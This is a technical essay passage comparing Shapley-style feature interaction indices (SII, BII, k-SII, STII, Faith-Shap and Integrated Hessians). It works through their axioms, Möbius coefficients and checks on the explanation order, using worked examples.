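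Starting from the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, gives BII:

$$\mathrm{BII}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

In the running example, the pairs again score 5, 2 and 2, while the single features score 4.5, 2.5 and 1. The formulas for BII and the Fourier coefficients differ only by a factor that depends on the size of $S$, so $\mathrm{BII}(S) = (-2)^{|S|} F(S)$. For instance, the pair 12 has a Fourier coefficient of 1.25 and a BII of 4 × 1.25 = 5. BII can therefore be calculated directly from estimates of the Fourier coefficients.

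Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue for BII on different grounds. They show that it is the only index with four properties:

- Symmetry, as before.
- Generalized 2-efficiency: if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score, alone or together with any other set, is the sum of the scores of its two parts.
- The limit condition: the set of all features scores $m(N)$.
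- Monotonicity: if the derivatives of $S$ are at least as large in one model as in another in every context, and larger in at least one, its score is larger too. If the derivatives are all equal, so are the scores.

The case for the merging property comes from text, where one program may split "isn't" into "is" and "n't" and another may leave it whole. Under BII, the scores of the two pieces add up to the score of the whole word. The Shapley value lacks this property. Merging features 2 and 3 of the running example gives a two-player game in which the merged feature adds 0 when it arrives first and 7 when it arrives second, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 3.5. The separate Banzhaf values, 2.5 and 1, also add up to 3.5, but the separate Shapley values, 2.83 and 1.33, add up to 4.17.

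Neither SII nor BII divides the prediction among the sets. The SII scores of single features are the Shapley values, which add up to the prediction of 9, and the pair scores add another 9. For a product of $n$ features, the pair scores alone add up to $n/2$, although the prediction is 1. This inflation is harmless if each score is read as an average derivative, but anyone who reads the scores as parts of the prediction will count the same effect several times.

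### Making the scores add up

Efficiency for an interaction index means that the scores of all non-empty sets up to size $k$ add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Three indices have this property. The simplest, k-SII, keeps SII at size $k$ and corrects the scores of smaller sets. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, who call the scores n-Shapley values, define them recursively. Written out, their recursion gives

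$$\text{k-SII}(S) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-|S|} B_j \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |K| = j}} \mathrm{SII}(S \cup K),$$

where the $B_j$ are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these are the numbers that make the total come out right.

At order 2, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from each of its members. Feature 1 gets 4.83 − (5 + 2)/2 = 1.33, feature 2 gets 2.83 − (5 + 2)/2 = −0.67, and feature 3 gets 1.33 − (2 + 2)/2 = −0.67. These scores and the pair scores of 5, 2 and 2 sum to 9. At order 3, the correction also adds one sixth of the triple's score of 4 to each single feature and subtracts half of it from each pair. The singles become 2, 0 and 0, and the pairs become 3, 0 and 0. These are the Möbius coefficients, as they must be when $k = n$.

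The negative scores at order 2 come from how each set's coefficient is shared. In a set of size $t > 2$, each pair receives $1/(t-1)$ of the coefficient. These shares add up to more than the whole coefficient, so each single feature receives a negative share, $1/t - 1/2$, to cancel the excess. For a three-way term, this share is −1/6.

STII avoids such corrections by leaving small sets alone. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define it as

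$$\mathrm{STII}(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k, \\[4pt] \displaystyle \sum_{T \supseteq S} \binom{|T|}{k}^{-1} m(T) & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

For a set of $k$ features, this is a weighted average of the derivatives $\Delta_S v(T)$, in which each context of $t$ features has weight $k \, t! \, (n-t-1)!/n!$. The weights come from random arrival orders, as they do for SII, but the members of $S$ arrive separately, and the context contains only the features that arrive before all of them. Feature 3 arrives before both 1 and 2 in one third of the orders, so the pair 12 scores (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 7 = 4.33. The other two pairs score 1.33 each, and the single features keep their Möbius coefficients of 2, 0 and 0.

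Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursion axiom with efficiency and a new axiom, interaction distribution: when a function is the AND of the features in a set $T$, every strict subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ features scores zero. A short proof shows that only STII satisfies all the axioms. It starts with the AND of a set $T$ that has at least $k$ features. The dummy property gives zero to any set containing a feature outside $T$, and interaction distribution gives zero to any subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ features. This leaves the subsets of $T$ with exactly $k$ features. Their scores add up to 1 by efficiency and are equal by symmetry, so each is $1/\binom{|T|}{k}$. If $T$ has fewer than $k$ features, the same axioms give $T$ the entire score of 1. Linearity then extends the result from ANDs to every value function.

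The "Taylor" in Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) comes from the Taylor series. If every feature in the running example is present to the same degree $x$, the polynomial becomes $2x + 3x^2 + 4x^3$. A first-order expansion around zero gives $2x$, which accounts for 2 of the 9 points at $x = 1$. STII at order 2 divides the remaining 7 among the pairs.

### The best-fitting scores

Faith-Shap starts from a different property of the Shapley value. Suppose someone wants to predict $v(S)$ for every coalition by adding up one score per feature in $S$. In general no set of scores does this exactly, but the Shapley values give the smallest weighted squared error if the weight of a coalition is

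$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|} \, |S| \, (n-|S|)}$$

and the fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. Faith-Shap keeps the same weights and the same two constraints, but allows a score for every set of up to $k$ features. It minimises

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S, \, |T| \le k} E(T) \Big)^2.$$

Tsai and colleagues prove that among all indices that come from a weighted fit of this kind, only this one satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and efficiency. In terms of the Möbius coefficients, and with $s$ and $t$ for the sizes of $S$ and $T$, the solution is

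$$E(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-s} \binom{k}{s} \frac{s}{k+s} \sum_{T \supset S, \; t > k} m(T) \, \binom{t-1}{k} \Big/ \binom{k+t-1}{k+s}.$$

For a four-way term with coefficient 1 at order 2, each pair gets (1/2) × (3/5) = 3/10 and each single feature gets −(2/3) × (3/10) = −1/5. The scores of the six pairs and four single features add up to 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. If every coalition has the same finite weight instead, the best fit is the index Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. Its scores for sets of size $k$ equal BII, but it does not satisfy efficiency.

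These are the scores for the running example at explanation order 2:

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 4.83 | 2.83 | 1.33 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| BII | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| k-SII | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| STII | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

k-SII and Faith-Shap give the same scores here, but they differ on the four-way term. The next table shows what each efficient index predicts for that term when its scores serve as a model of $v$. The true output is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise.

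| Features kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k-SII | 0 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 |
| STII | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With the weights above, Faith-Shap's squared error is about half that of STII, but only 6% below that of k-SII. So in this example, the choice between k-SII and Faith-Shap matters much less than the choice between either of them and STII.

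### Which axioms should an index keep?

All five indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy property. They divide over the other axioms.

| Index | Efficiency | Recursion | Merging | Interaction distribution | Best fit with efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | no | yes | no | no | no |
| BII | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| k-SII | yes | no | no | no | no |
| STII | yes | no | no | yes | no |
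| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The argument for interaction distribution is that a feature's individual score should describe what that feature does by itself. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c \, x_1x_2x_3$, where it seems natural to give each feature 1 and divide $c$ equally among the pairs, as STII does. SII gives each pair $c/2$, and the k-SII correction to the single-feature scores then leaves each feature with $1 - c/6$ (the paper mistakenly prints $1 - c/3$). This score is negative when $c$ is above 6, even though adding a feature never lowers the output.

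This example predates Faith-Shap, but Faith-Shap gives the same scores as k-SII for it, so the objection applies to both. The running example has the same problem. Feature 3 adds either 0 or 4 points, depending on the context, but its score is −0.67. A user who saw only that score would conclude that masking feature 3 raises the output.

One defense of Faith-Shap is that its scores are coefficients in a fitted formula and only make sense together. The pair scores of 5, 2 and 2 include part of the three-way term even when the third feature is absent, but the lower single-feature scores partly offset this, so Faith-Shap is off by 0.67 on each of the six coalitions with one or two features. STII is exact for the three single features but too high by 1.33 for each of the three pairs, so its total squared error is twice Faith-Shap's.

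Tsai and colleagues object to interaction distribution because it makes all scores below order $k$ depend on nearly empty inputs. They imagine a project that needs at least two people. A team of two or more earns one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair of members because some pairs do not get along, and a person working alone earns nothing. There are eleven people. At order 2 the indices give these scores:

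| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.5 | 0 |
| BII | 0.51 | −0.113 |
| STII | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

STII gives each pair a positive score, even though each pair costs the team 0.1. The single scores are zero because nobody earns anything alone, so STII has to divide the full team's 5.5 units among the 55 pairs. If each pair costs 0.2 instead, the full team earns zero and every STII score is zero, although every team of two to ten people makes a profit.

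A small change to the example shows how sensitive STII is. If a person working alone earned one unit, the formula would hold for every coalition, and STII would return 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair. This would change only 11 of the 2,048 coalition values, but it would reverse the sign of the pair scores. Such sensitivity is a serious weakness for explaining machine-learning models, because inputs with nearly everything masked are often the least like the training data. But 0.95 is not obviously the right score for someone who earns nothing alone. Tsai and colleagues justify it by saying that a person's score should reflect what they add to larger teams, which already assumes that interaction distribution is wrong.

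Majority voting produces a similar disagreement. Suppose a function of three features outputs 1 if at least two are present. Dhamdhere and colleagues say that such a function is all about interaction, and STII at order 2 is consistent with this, giving 1/3 to each pair and nothing to single features. SII gives every pair zero because a pair's derivative is +1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. Dhamdhere and colleagues count this zero against SII. Faith-Shap also gives the pairs zero, but gives each feature 1/3, so it describes majority voting as purely additive. This description fits the six intermediate coalitions better than STII's, with half the squared error, but is misleading about how the function works. Dhamdhere and colleagues also call the SII of −2 for the whole triple non-intuitive, but −2 is the triple's Möbius coefficient, and STII gives the same value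 at order 3.

These conflicts arise only when some set larger than $k$ has a nonzero coefficient. Otherwise, k-SII, STII and Faith-Shap all return the Möbius coefficients unchanged. When the indices do conflict, the choice depends on what the scores are for. Faith-Shap suits predicting the output under other masks, and STII suits keeping large interactions out of the scores of small sets. BII is attractive when the division into features is arbitrary, as it is for pieces of words. In the *SHAP-IQ* paper, Fumagalli and colleagues call the right extension of the Shapley value an open question. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is improbable, because different reasonable combinations of axioms each lead to a different method. The examples above support them, since STII and Faith-Shap each fail on a case that the other handles well.

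### Gradient-based relatives

The indices so far compare inputs in which each feature is either present or replaced. If the user can compute the model's derivatives, another family of methods is available. Most of these methods build on Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big) \, dt.$$

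Integrated Gradients scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as Shapley values do, but they also depend on the function's form. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input $(2, 2)$ with the baseline $x'$ at zero, the Shapley value gives each feature half of the output. Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, giving feature 1 a share of 100/101, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider much more equitable.

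Integrated Hessians extends the method to pairs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observe that the score of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can explain that score in turn. For two different features the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1 u \ln(1/u) \, f_{ij}\big(x' + u(x - x')\big) \, du,$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the second derivative of $f$ with respect to features $i$ and $j$.

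The pair's total score is $\Gamma_{ij} + \Gamma_{ji}$, and $\Gamma_{ii}$ is the score of the single feature $i$. The scores of all pairs and single features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

One example is a network that computes exclusive-or, with an output near 1 when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as when both are off. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction that cancels the two separate effects. It needs the integral along the path because the function is flat at the input itself, so the second derivatives there would not capture this interaction.

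Many networks need an adjustment first because they are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$. Such networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the smooth function $\log(1 + e^{\beta z})/\beta$ after training, which changes the outputs very little and requires no retraining. *SmoothHess* (2023) leaves the network unchanged and smooths its output by averaging over Gaussian noise around the input. It estimates the second derivatives of the smoothed function from gradients alone, but storing one for every pair of input features takes about $10^{10}$ numbers for a typical ImageNet picture. *H-Sets* (2026) uses second derivatives to search for larger interacting sets in image classifiers.

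Lundstrom and Razaviyayn apply Integrated Hessians to a monomial, a product of powers $x_1^{m_1} \cdots x_n^{m_n}$, with a baseline of zero. If $M$ is the sum of the exponents, the pair $ij$ receives a share of $2m_im_j/M^2$ and feature $i$ alone receives $m_i^2/M^2$. For $x_1x_2$, the pair gets only one half and each feature gets one quarter. Applying the Shapley value twice gives the same split, so Integrated Hessians also fails the baseline test.

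The running example shows the size of the leak when read as the polynomial $2x_1 + 3x_1x_2 + 4x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1). The pair 12 scores 3/2 + 8/9 = 2.39, which is below its Möbius coefficient of 3 even though the score includes part of the three-way term. Feature 3 scores 0.44, although it has no effect on its own.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two remedies. An augmented version of Integrated Hessians gives each single-feature and pair synergy entirely to its own set, and applies the original rule only to monomials with three or more variables. Sum of Powers also gives each small synergy entirely to its own set. It divides every larger monomial among sets of size $k$, as STII does, but gives more to sets whose features have higher powers. For $x_1^{100}x_2x_3$ at order 2, the pairs 12 and 13 each get about 49.5% and the pair 23 gets about 1%, whereas STII gives each pair one third.

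Both methods and the original extend to any order. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave the rule for applying Integrated Gradients $k$ times, and Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) later developed the idea into a general theory in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. They treat scoring feature $i$ as an operator $A_i$ that turns one function into another, so a third-order score is $A_iA_jA_kf$. Summing these scores over the last index gives the second-order scores, and summing again gives Integrated Gradients.

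A test of the theory used a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, trained on 500 noisy samples from a function of eight features. The function contains two three-way products, $3x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_6x_7x_8$, one pairwise product, $x_5x_6$, and separate effects for features 4 and 5. The trained model's second- and third-order scores showed the expected pattern of interactions.

The test concerned which features interact, and the sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. By the monomial rule, the score for all three features in a three-feature product is only 6/27 = 2/9 of the product's value. The rest goes to scores with a repeated index, such as $A_1A_1A_2f$, which involve only one or two of the features. For a product of $t$ features, the score for all $t$ features is $t!/t^t$ of the product's value, which falls to 9% for four features and less than 0.04% for ten. The unaugmented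 method can therefore make a model's highest-order term look negligible even when that term accounts for the whole prediction.

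## When does an index return the true highest-order term?

The indices in the previous section differ in how much of a large set's coefficient they assign to the smaller sets inside it. They all return the Möbius coefficient $m(S)$ for a feature set $S$ if every strict superset of $S$ has a coefficient of zero. In that case, $\Delta_S v(T) = m(S)$ in every context $T$, so any weighted sum of these derivatives whose weights add up to 1 is also $m(S)$.

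### Why the indices agree

The proof begins with $u_R$, the AND of a set $R$. If $R$ lacks some member $i$ of $S$, adding $i$ to a coalition never changes $u_R$, so the terms with and without $i$ cancel and $\Delta_S u_R(T) = 0$. If $R$ contains all of $S$, then $u_R(T \cup L)$ is 1 only when $L = S$ and $T$ contains the rest of $R$. The derivative is then 1 if $T$ contains the rest of $R$ and 0 otherwise. Since $v$ is the sum of the ANDs weighted by their coefficients, and the derivative is linear,

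$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{U \subseteq T} m(S \cup U).$$

The term with $U = \varnothing$ is $m(S)$. Every other term belongs to a strict superset of $S$ and is zero by assumption, which proves the result.

The converse also holds. If the derivative of $S$ is the same in every context, comparing the empty context with $\{i\}$ gives $m(S \cup i) = 0$ for each outside feature $i$. Comparing the empty context with contexts of two features then gives $m = 0$ for every superset of $S$ with two extra features, and so on up to $N$.

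It remains to show that the weights add up to 1. They are the probabilities of the contexts in the random experiment from the previous section, and each run computes the derivative of $S$ in exactly one context. This argument covers SII and BII for sets of any size, and STII and Faith-Shap for sets of size $k$. Tsai and colleagues also prove that the weights add up to 1 for Faith-Shap directly from the formula for its weights. In *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, Marichal and Mathonet (2007) work with the general class of indices that have non-negative weights adding up to 1, and the result holds for all of them.

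If $k$ is larger than $|S|$, STII equals $m(S)$ by definition. Faith-Shap adds only multiples of the coefficients of strict supersets, which are zero here. The correction in k-SII adds SII scores of strict supersets, which are also zero. As shown earlier, the Fourier coefficient is then $m(S)/(-2)^{|S|}$.

In the running example at order 3, SII, BII, k-SII, STII and Faith-Shap all give the set 123 a score of 4, and its Fourier coefficient is 4/(−8) = −0.5. This is an easy case, because the set of all features has only one context, the empty one. A harder case adds a fourth feature:

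$$v' = 2x_1 + 3x_1x_2 + 4x_1x_2x_3 + x_4 + 5x_1x_4.$$

The triple 123 now has two contexts, with and without feature 4, and its derivative is 4 in both. The pair 14 is also a highest-order term, and its derivative is 5 in all four of its contexts. An order-2 explanation therefore scores this pair correctly even though the model also has the three-way term 123. Only the supersets of $S$ matter, so $k$ can be lower than the model's highest order.

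The result does not hold for every score for a group of features. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues) describes "generalized values", which average the joint contribution $v(T \cup S) - v(T)$ without subtracting the effects of smaller sets. For the triple in the running example, they give 9 instead of 4. Integrated Gradients applied three times gives 4 × 2/9 ≈ 0.89.

### Models with a known maximum order

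*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) defines a game as $k$-additive if its Möbius coefficients $m(S)$ are zero for all sets $S$ of more than $k$ features. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) instead requires SII to be zero for those sets. The two definitions are equivalent. The SII of a set is a weighted sum of the coefficients of that set and its supersets, so it is zero above size $k$ if the coefficients are. Conversely, if SII is zero above size $k$, then $m(N) = \mathrm{SII}(N) = 0$, because the full feature set $N$ has no larger supersets. The SII of a set with $n-1$ features then equals its own coefficient, which must also be zero, and the same argument applies to each smaller size down to $k+1$.

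A 2-additive game has $n(n+1)/2$ coefficients, and a 3-additive game has $n(n^2+5)/6$. For the molecule of 30 atoms, a 3-additive game would have 4,525.

The model and the masking rule determine the maximum order of the game, while the user chooses the explanation order. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the earlier claim that k-SII, STII and Faith-Shap return the Möbius coefficients when $k$ is large enough. Their proof covers generalized additive models, which are sums of functions of a few variables each, provided that the method for replacing absent features does not itself introduce interactions. They also tested the order-1 case by training an additive model on US census data and running the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. The Shapley values for one feature lay almost exactly on the curve that the model had learned for that feature.

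Sometimes the architecture guarantees a maximum order. A decision tree of depth three tests at most three features on the way to any leaf, so the raw output of a sum of such trees has order at most three under a fixed baseline. A similar limit holds for some graph neural networks, in which each atom's internal representation depends only on atoms within a fixed number of bonds. Muschalik and colleagues prove that if the network's final stage combines these representations linearly, a set of atoms can have a nonzero coefficient only if it fits inside one such neighbourhood. This reduced the number of model calls needed to compute exact interactions for the 30-atom molecule from about a billion to 7,693. In networks with a more complex final stage, they found interactions that extended beyond single neighbourhoods.

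### When the explanation order is too low

If a set of size $k$ has supersets with non-zero coefficients, its score mixes its own coefficient with shares of theirs. Marichal and Mathonet give an example with four features that shows how misleading the mixture can be. Features 1, 2 and 3 each have a coefficient of 0.3, and so does each pair among them. The triple 123 has −0.84, the set of all four has 0.04, and every other coefficient is zero. These are the scores of two pairs at order 2:

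| | Pair 12 | Pair 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0.300 | 0 |
| SII and k-SII | −0.107 | 0.013 |
| BII | −0.110 | 0.010 |
| STII | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.108 | 0.012 |

Features 1 and 2 reinforce each other when the other features are absent, but every index except STII gives the pair a negative score. STII gives the pair a score less than a tenth of its coefficient.

The scores alone do not reveal whether any mixing has occurred. Take the running example's six k-SII scores at order 2 and use them as the Möbius coefficients of a new game:

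$$w = \tfrac{4}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 5x_1x_2 + 2x_1x_3 + 2x_2x_3.$$

This game has no three-way term, so an order-2 explanation returns its coefficients exactly. The two games therefore have the same k-SII scores, and the same Faith-Shap scores, but different outputs:

| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
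| $w$ | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 9 |

STII and BII do distinguish these two games, but with six features there is a game that all five indices miss:

$$g = (x_1 - x_2)(x_3 - x_4)(x_5 - x_6).$$

Multiplying out gives eight three-way terms, four with a coefficient of +1 and four with −1. The pair 13 is in two of them, 135 with +1 and 136 with −1. An index gives the pair the same share of both because they are the same size, so the shares cancel. The same happens for every other pair and every individual feature. At order 2, all of $g$'s scores are therefore zero, as they are for a model that ignores its input. Adding $100g$ to any model of six features would leave its order-2 scores unchanged. Bordt and von Luxburg point out more generally that different functions can have the same scores whenever $k$ is less than $n$.

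### Lower-order scores still depend on the index

The indices agree on the highest-order term but not on smaller sets of features. In the running example, every index gives the triple a score of 4 at order 3, but feature 1 scores 4.83 under SII, 4.5 under BII and 2 under the other three indices.

Even the sign of a smaller set's score can depend on the index. Tsai and colleagues imagine a family of eleven, each of whom can run a wind turbine that earns 3 units. Building $x$ turbines costs $x + 2\ln(x+1)$, so each additional one costs less than the last, except that a single turbine costs nothing because the family already owns one. At order 2, each pair of relatives scores −0.29 under STII, −0.12 under SII, 0.07 under Faith-Shap and 0.09 under BII. At order 11, all four indices would give the whole family a coefficient of about 26. This coefficient is larger than the family's total profit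 of 17, and nearly all of it comes from a single turbine being free. A correct highest-order term can therefore reflect an exception for very small coalitions and be a poor guide to how larger ones work.

### Checking the explanation order

You can check the explanation order by recomputing the scores at order $k+1$. For a model with few features, all $2^n$ outputs can be stored, and a higher order then takes only more arithmetic. In the running example, going from order 2 to order 3 reveals the triple's score of 4 and lowers the k-SII score of the pair 13 from 2 to 0. For $g$, it reveals eight triples with scores of +1 or −1.

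When $k$ increases, the new scores matter more than changes in the old ones, which can stay the same for purely algebraic reasons. Single-feature STII scores are the same for every $k \ge 2$. For every model, single-feature k-SII scores are the same at orders 3 and 4 because the correction between those orders is multiplied by the Bernoulli number $B_3$, which is zero. Even the new scores can miss an interaction that is two orders higher. For example, multiplying $g$ by $(x_7 - x_8)$ gives a game that has sixteen four-way terms, but all its scores are zero at orders 2 and 3.

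Comparing SII with BII can also reveal higher-order terms, and it needs no extra computation if both are available. Both indices give a set half of the coefficient of a superset with one more feature. For a superset with two more features, SII gives the set 1/3 of the coefficient and BII gives it 1/4. If a feature's Shapley and Banzhaf values differ, the model must therefore have a term of order three or more. In the running example, they differ by 4 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.33 for each feature. Equal values do not rule out such a term, since both values are zero for $g$.

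#### Changing the context

A second approach is to test whether $\Delta_S v(T)$ depends on $T$. The simplest version compares its value when no other features are present with its value when all of them are. The difference is the sum of the coefficients of all strict supersets of $S$, and measuring it takes $2^{|S|+1}$ model runs, or eight for a pair. For the pair 12 in the running example, the derivatives are 3 and 7, and their difference is the missing 4. For the pair 13 in $g$, both are 0 because the two superset coefficients cancel.

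Adding intermediate contexts does not help if the results are averaged by size. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures the average derivative of a pair separately for each number of other features present. (It calls this number the "order" of the interaction, so a high-order interaction there is still between two features.) *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses a similar profile, letting every other feature be present to the same degree $t$ between 0 and 1. The derivative of $S$ then becomes a polynomial:

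$$\sum_{T \supseteq S} m(T) \, t^{|T|-|S|}.$$

For the pair 12 in the running example, this is $3 + 4t$, where $t$ corresponds to $p$ in the random experiment. The indices differ only in how they weight the values of $t$. For the pair 13 in $g$, the same quantity is $t - t = 0$, so no choice of weights can recover the missing terms.

Looking at individual contexts avoids this cancellation. The derivative of the pair 13 in $g$ is +1 if feature 5 is present without feature 6, −1 if 6 is present without 5, and 0 otherwise, so half of all contexts show that the pair is part of a larger interaction. But random contexts rarely reveal very large interactions. If two features interact only when ten particular others are all present, only one random context in 1,024 shows it, while the context with every feature present always does. It therefore makes sense to use both random contexts and the one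 with every feature present.

#### Measuring what a fit leaves unexplained

The third check fits the best formula of order $k$ to the model's outputs over random masks and measures $R^2$, the share of the variance that the formula explains. If every mask has equal weight, the unexplained share is the sum of $F(T)^2$ over all sets $T$ with more than $k$ elements, divided by the same sum over all non-empty sets.

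| Order of the fit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ for the running example | 74.8% | 97.3% | 100% |
| $R^2$ for $g$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Squared coefficients cannot cancel, so this check detects $g$. But it could easily lead someone to dismiss the three-way term in the running example, because that term's share of the variance is so small. The best order-2 fit is off by only 0.5 on every coalition, including the full input, where it gives 8.5. It gets this close by raising the pair coefficients from 3, 0 and 0 to 5, 2 and 2. A high $R^2$ means that a formula of order $k$ predicts the outputs well, but the coefficients above order $k$ may still be large.

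The order of a fitted surrogate can also be mistaken for the order of the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) calculates interaction scores from a surrogate that takes little compute to run, such as a linear formula with interaction terms up to order $k$. Such a formula is $k$-additive by construction, so its scores above size $k$ are zero under SII and BII, and all the indices agree at size $k$, even if the original model has interactions of much higher order. The method can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the difference between the model and the surrogate. Thies and colleagues found that the correction helps most for small games and low orders.

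Limited data create a similar problem. *Reasoning in the loop* (2026), a study of how eight mutations affect an antibody, chooses the order with a statistical score that penalizes extra terms. The score selects order 1 for three properties: binding, the temperature at which the antibody clumps, and how quickly it detaches from its target. The first two results use 58 measurements each, but the third uses only 14. An order-2 formula for eight mutations has 37 coefficients, so 14 measurements could hardly have supported it even if pairs did interact. The order-1 result for detachment is therefore only weak evidence that the mutations act independently.

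### When nothing is exactly zero

The theorem assumes that the larger coefficients are exactly zero, which is rare in a trained model unless its architecture guarantees it. The coefficient of a ten-feature set is an alternating sum of 1,024 outputs, and nothing in a neural network that mixes all its inputs in every layer makes such a sum exactly zero. The highest order, taken literally, would then usually be $n$, the number of features, even though its coefficient may be tiny.

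Bordt and von Luxburg report that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high degree, and that the amount of interaction varied greatly between classifiers and data sets. These results are a reason to measure each model's order rather than assume it is low. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* cites the same work as showing that large interactions barely exist in feature explanations, and argues that ignoring them is natural in that setting.

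In practice, defining the order therefore requires a threshold. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which studies interactions between the settings of a learning algorithm, groups the absolute values of the Möbius coefficients by set size to show the largest size at which they are still large. In Marichal and Mathonet's example, the largest absolute values at sizes one to four are 0.3, 0.3, 0.84 and 0.04. Without a threshold, the highest-order term is the four-way one, but a threshold of 0.05 excludes it and leaves the triple as the highest-order term.

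The small coefficients above the threshold size still affect the scores, but their effect has a limit. Suppose an index gives $S$ a share $q$ of the coefficient of a superset with one extra feature. Its shares of larger supersets are no bigger, so

$$|I(S) - m(S)| \le q \sum_{T \supsetneq S} |m(T)|.$$

For SII and BII, $q$ is 1/2, as it is for Faith-Shap on sets of size $k$. For STII on sets of size $k$, it is $1/(k+1)$. The triple in Marichal and Mathonet's example has one strict superset, with a coefficient of 0.04, so the bound is 0.02 for SII, BII and Faith-Shap, and 0.01 for STII at order 3. The triple's coefficient is −0.84 and its scores are −0.82 and −0.83, respectively, so the errors equal the bounds.

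The bound depends on the sum of the neglected coefficients, so it can be large even when each coefficient is small. In a model with 20 features, a triple has 131,071 strict supersets. If each had a coefficient of 0.001, the triple's BII would be off by about 1 and its SII by about 14.6. Real coefficients have mixed signs and partly cancel, but we can't rely on this without measuring it.

A more practical bound on the error is the largest difference between the derivative $\Delta_S v(T)$ in the empty context and in any other context. It holds because, at size $k$, each index is an average of the derivative over contexts, and $m(S)$ is the derivative in the empty context. A sample of contexts gives an estimate of this difference, but it may miss the context where the difference is largest.

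Some models have no useful cutoff. In the spam filter, all the coefficients have the same magnitude, so any cutoff low enough to keep the single-word terms also keeps the ten-way term.

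## How do the baseline and the output scale change the highest-order term?

For a given value function, all the indices give the same highest-order term. But the experimenter defines the value function by choosing a baseline, which replaces absent features, and an output scale. In a model of loan defaults, the baseline for an applicant's income could be zero, the average income or the incomes of many other applicants. The output could be a probability, its log-odds or the final decision. Changing the baseline can hide the highest-order term or change its size and sign, but only changing the output scale can create one that the model's formula lacks.

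### What the baseline cannot change

Suppose the model is a sum of functions that each use at most $d$ features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{|U| \le d} g_U(x_U).$$

Then $m(S) = 0$ for every set $S$ of more than $d$ features, for any input and baseline. For each function $g_U$, $S$ has more features than $U$, so some feature $i$ in $S$ is missing from $U$. Switching $i$ between its input value and its baseline value leaves $g_U$ unchanged, so the terms of $m(S)$ with and without $i$ cancel, as they did for the ANDs in the previous section. The Möbius transform is linear, so the coefficient for $f$ is also zero.

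The proof needs only that each function leaves out some member of $S$, however many other features it uses. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010) prove in *On decompositions of multivariate functions* that if $f$ has a decomposition in which no term uses all of $S$, then the coefficients of $S$ and all its supersets are zero. Their result holds for any replacement procedure that removes one feature at a time, provided that the order of removal does not matter. Numerical analysts call the baseline an anchor. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) relies on the same property to study only anchored decompositions.

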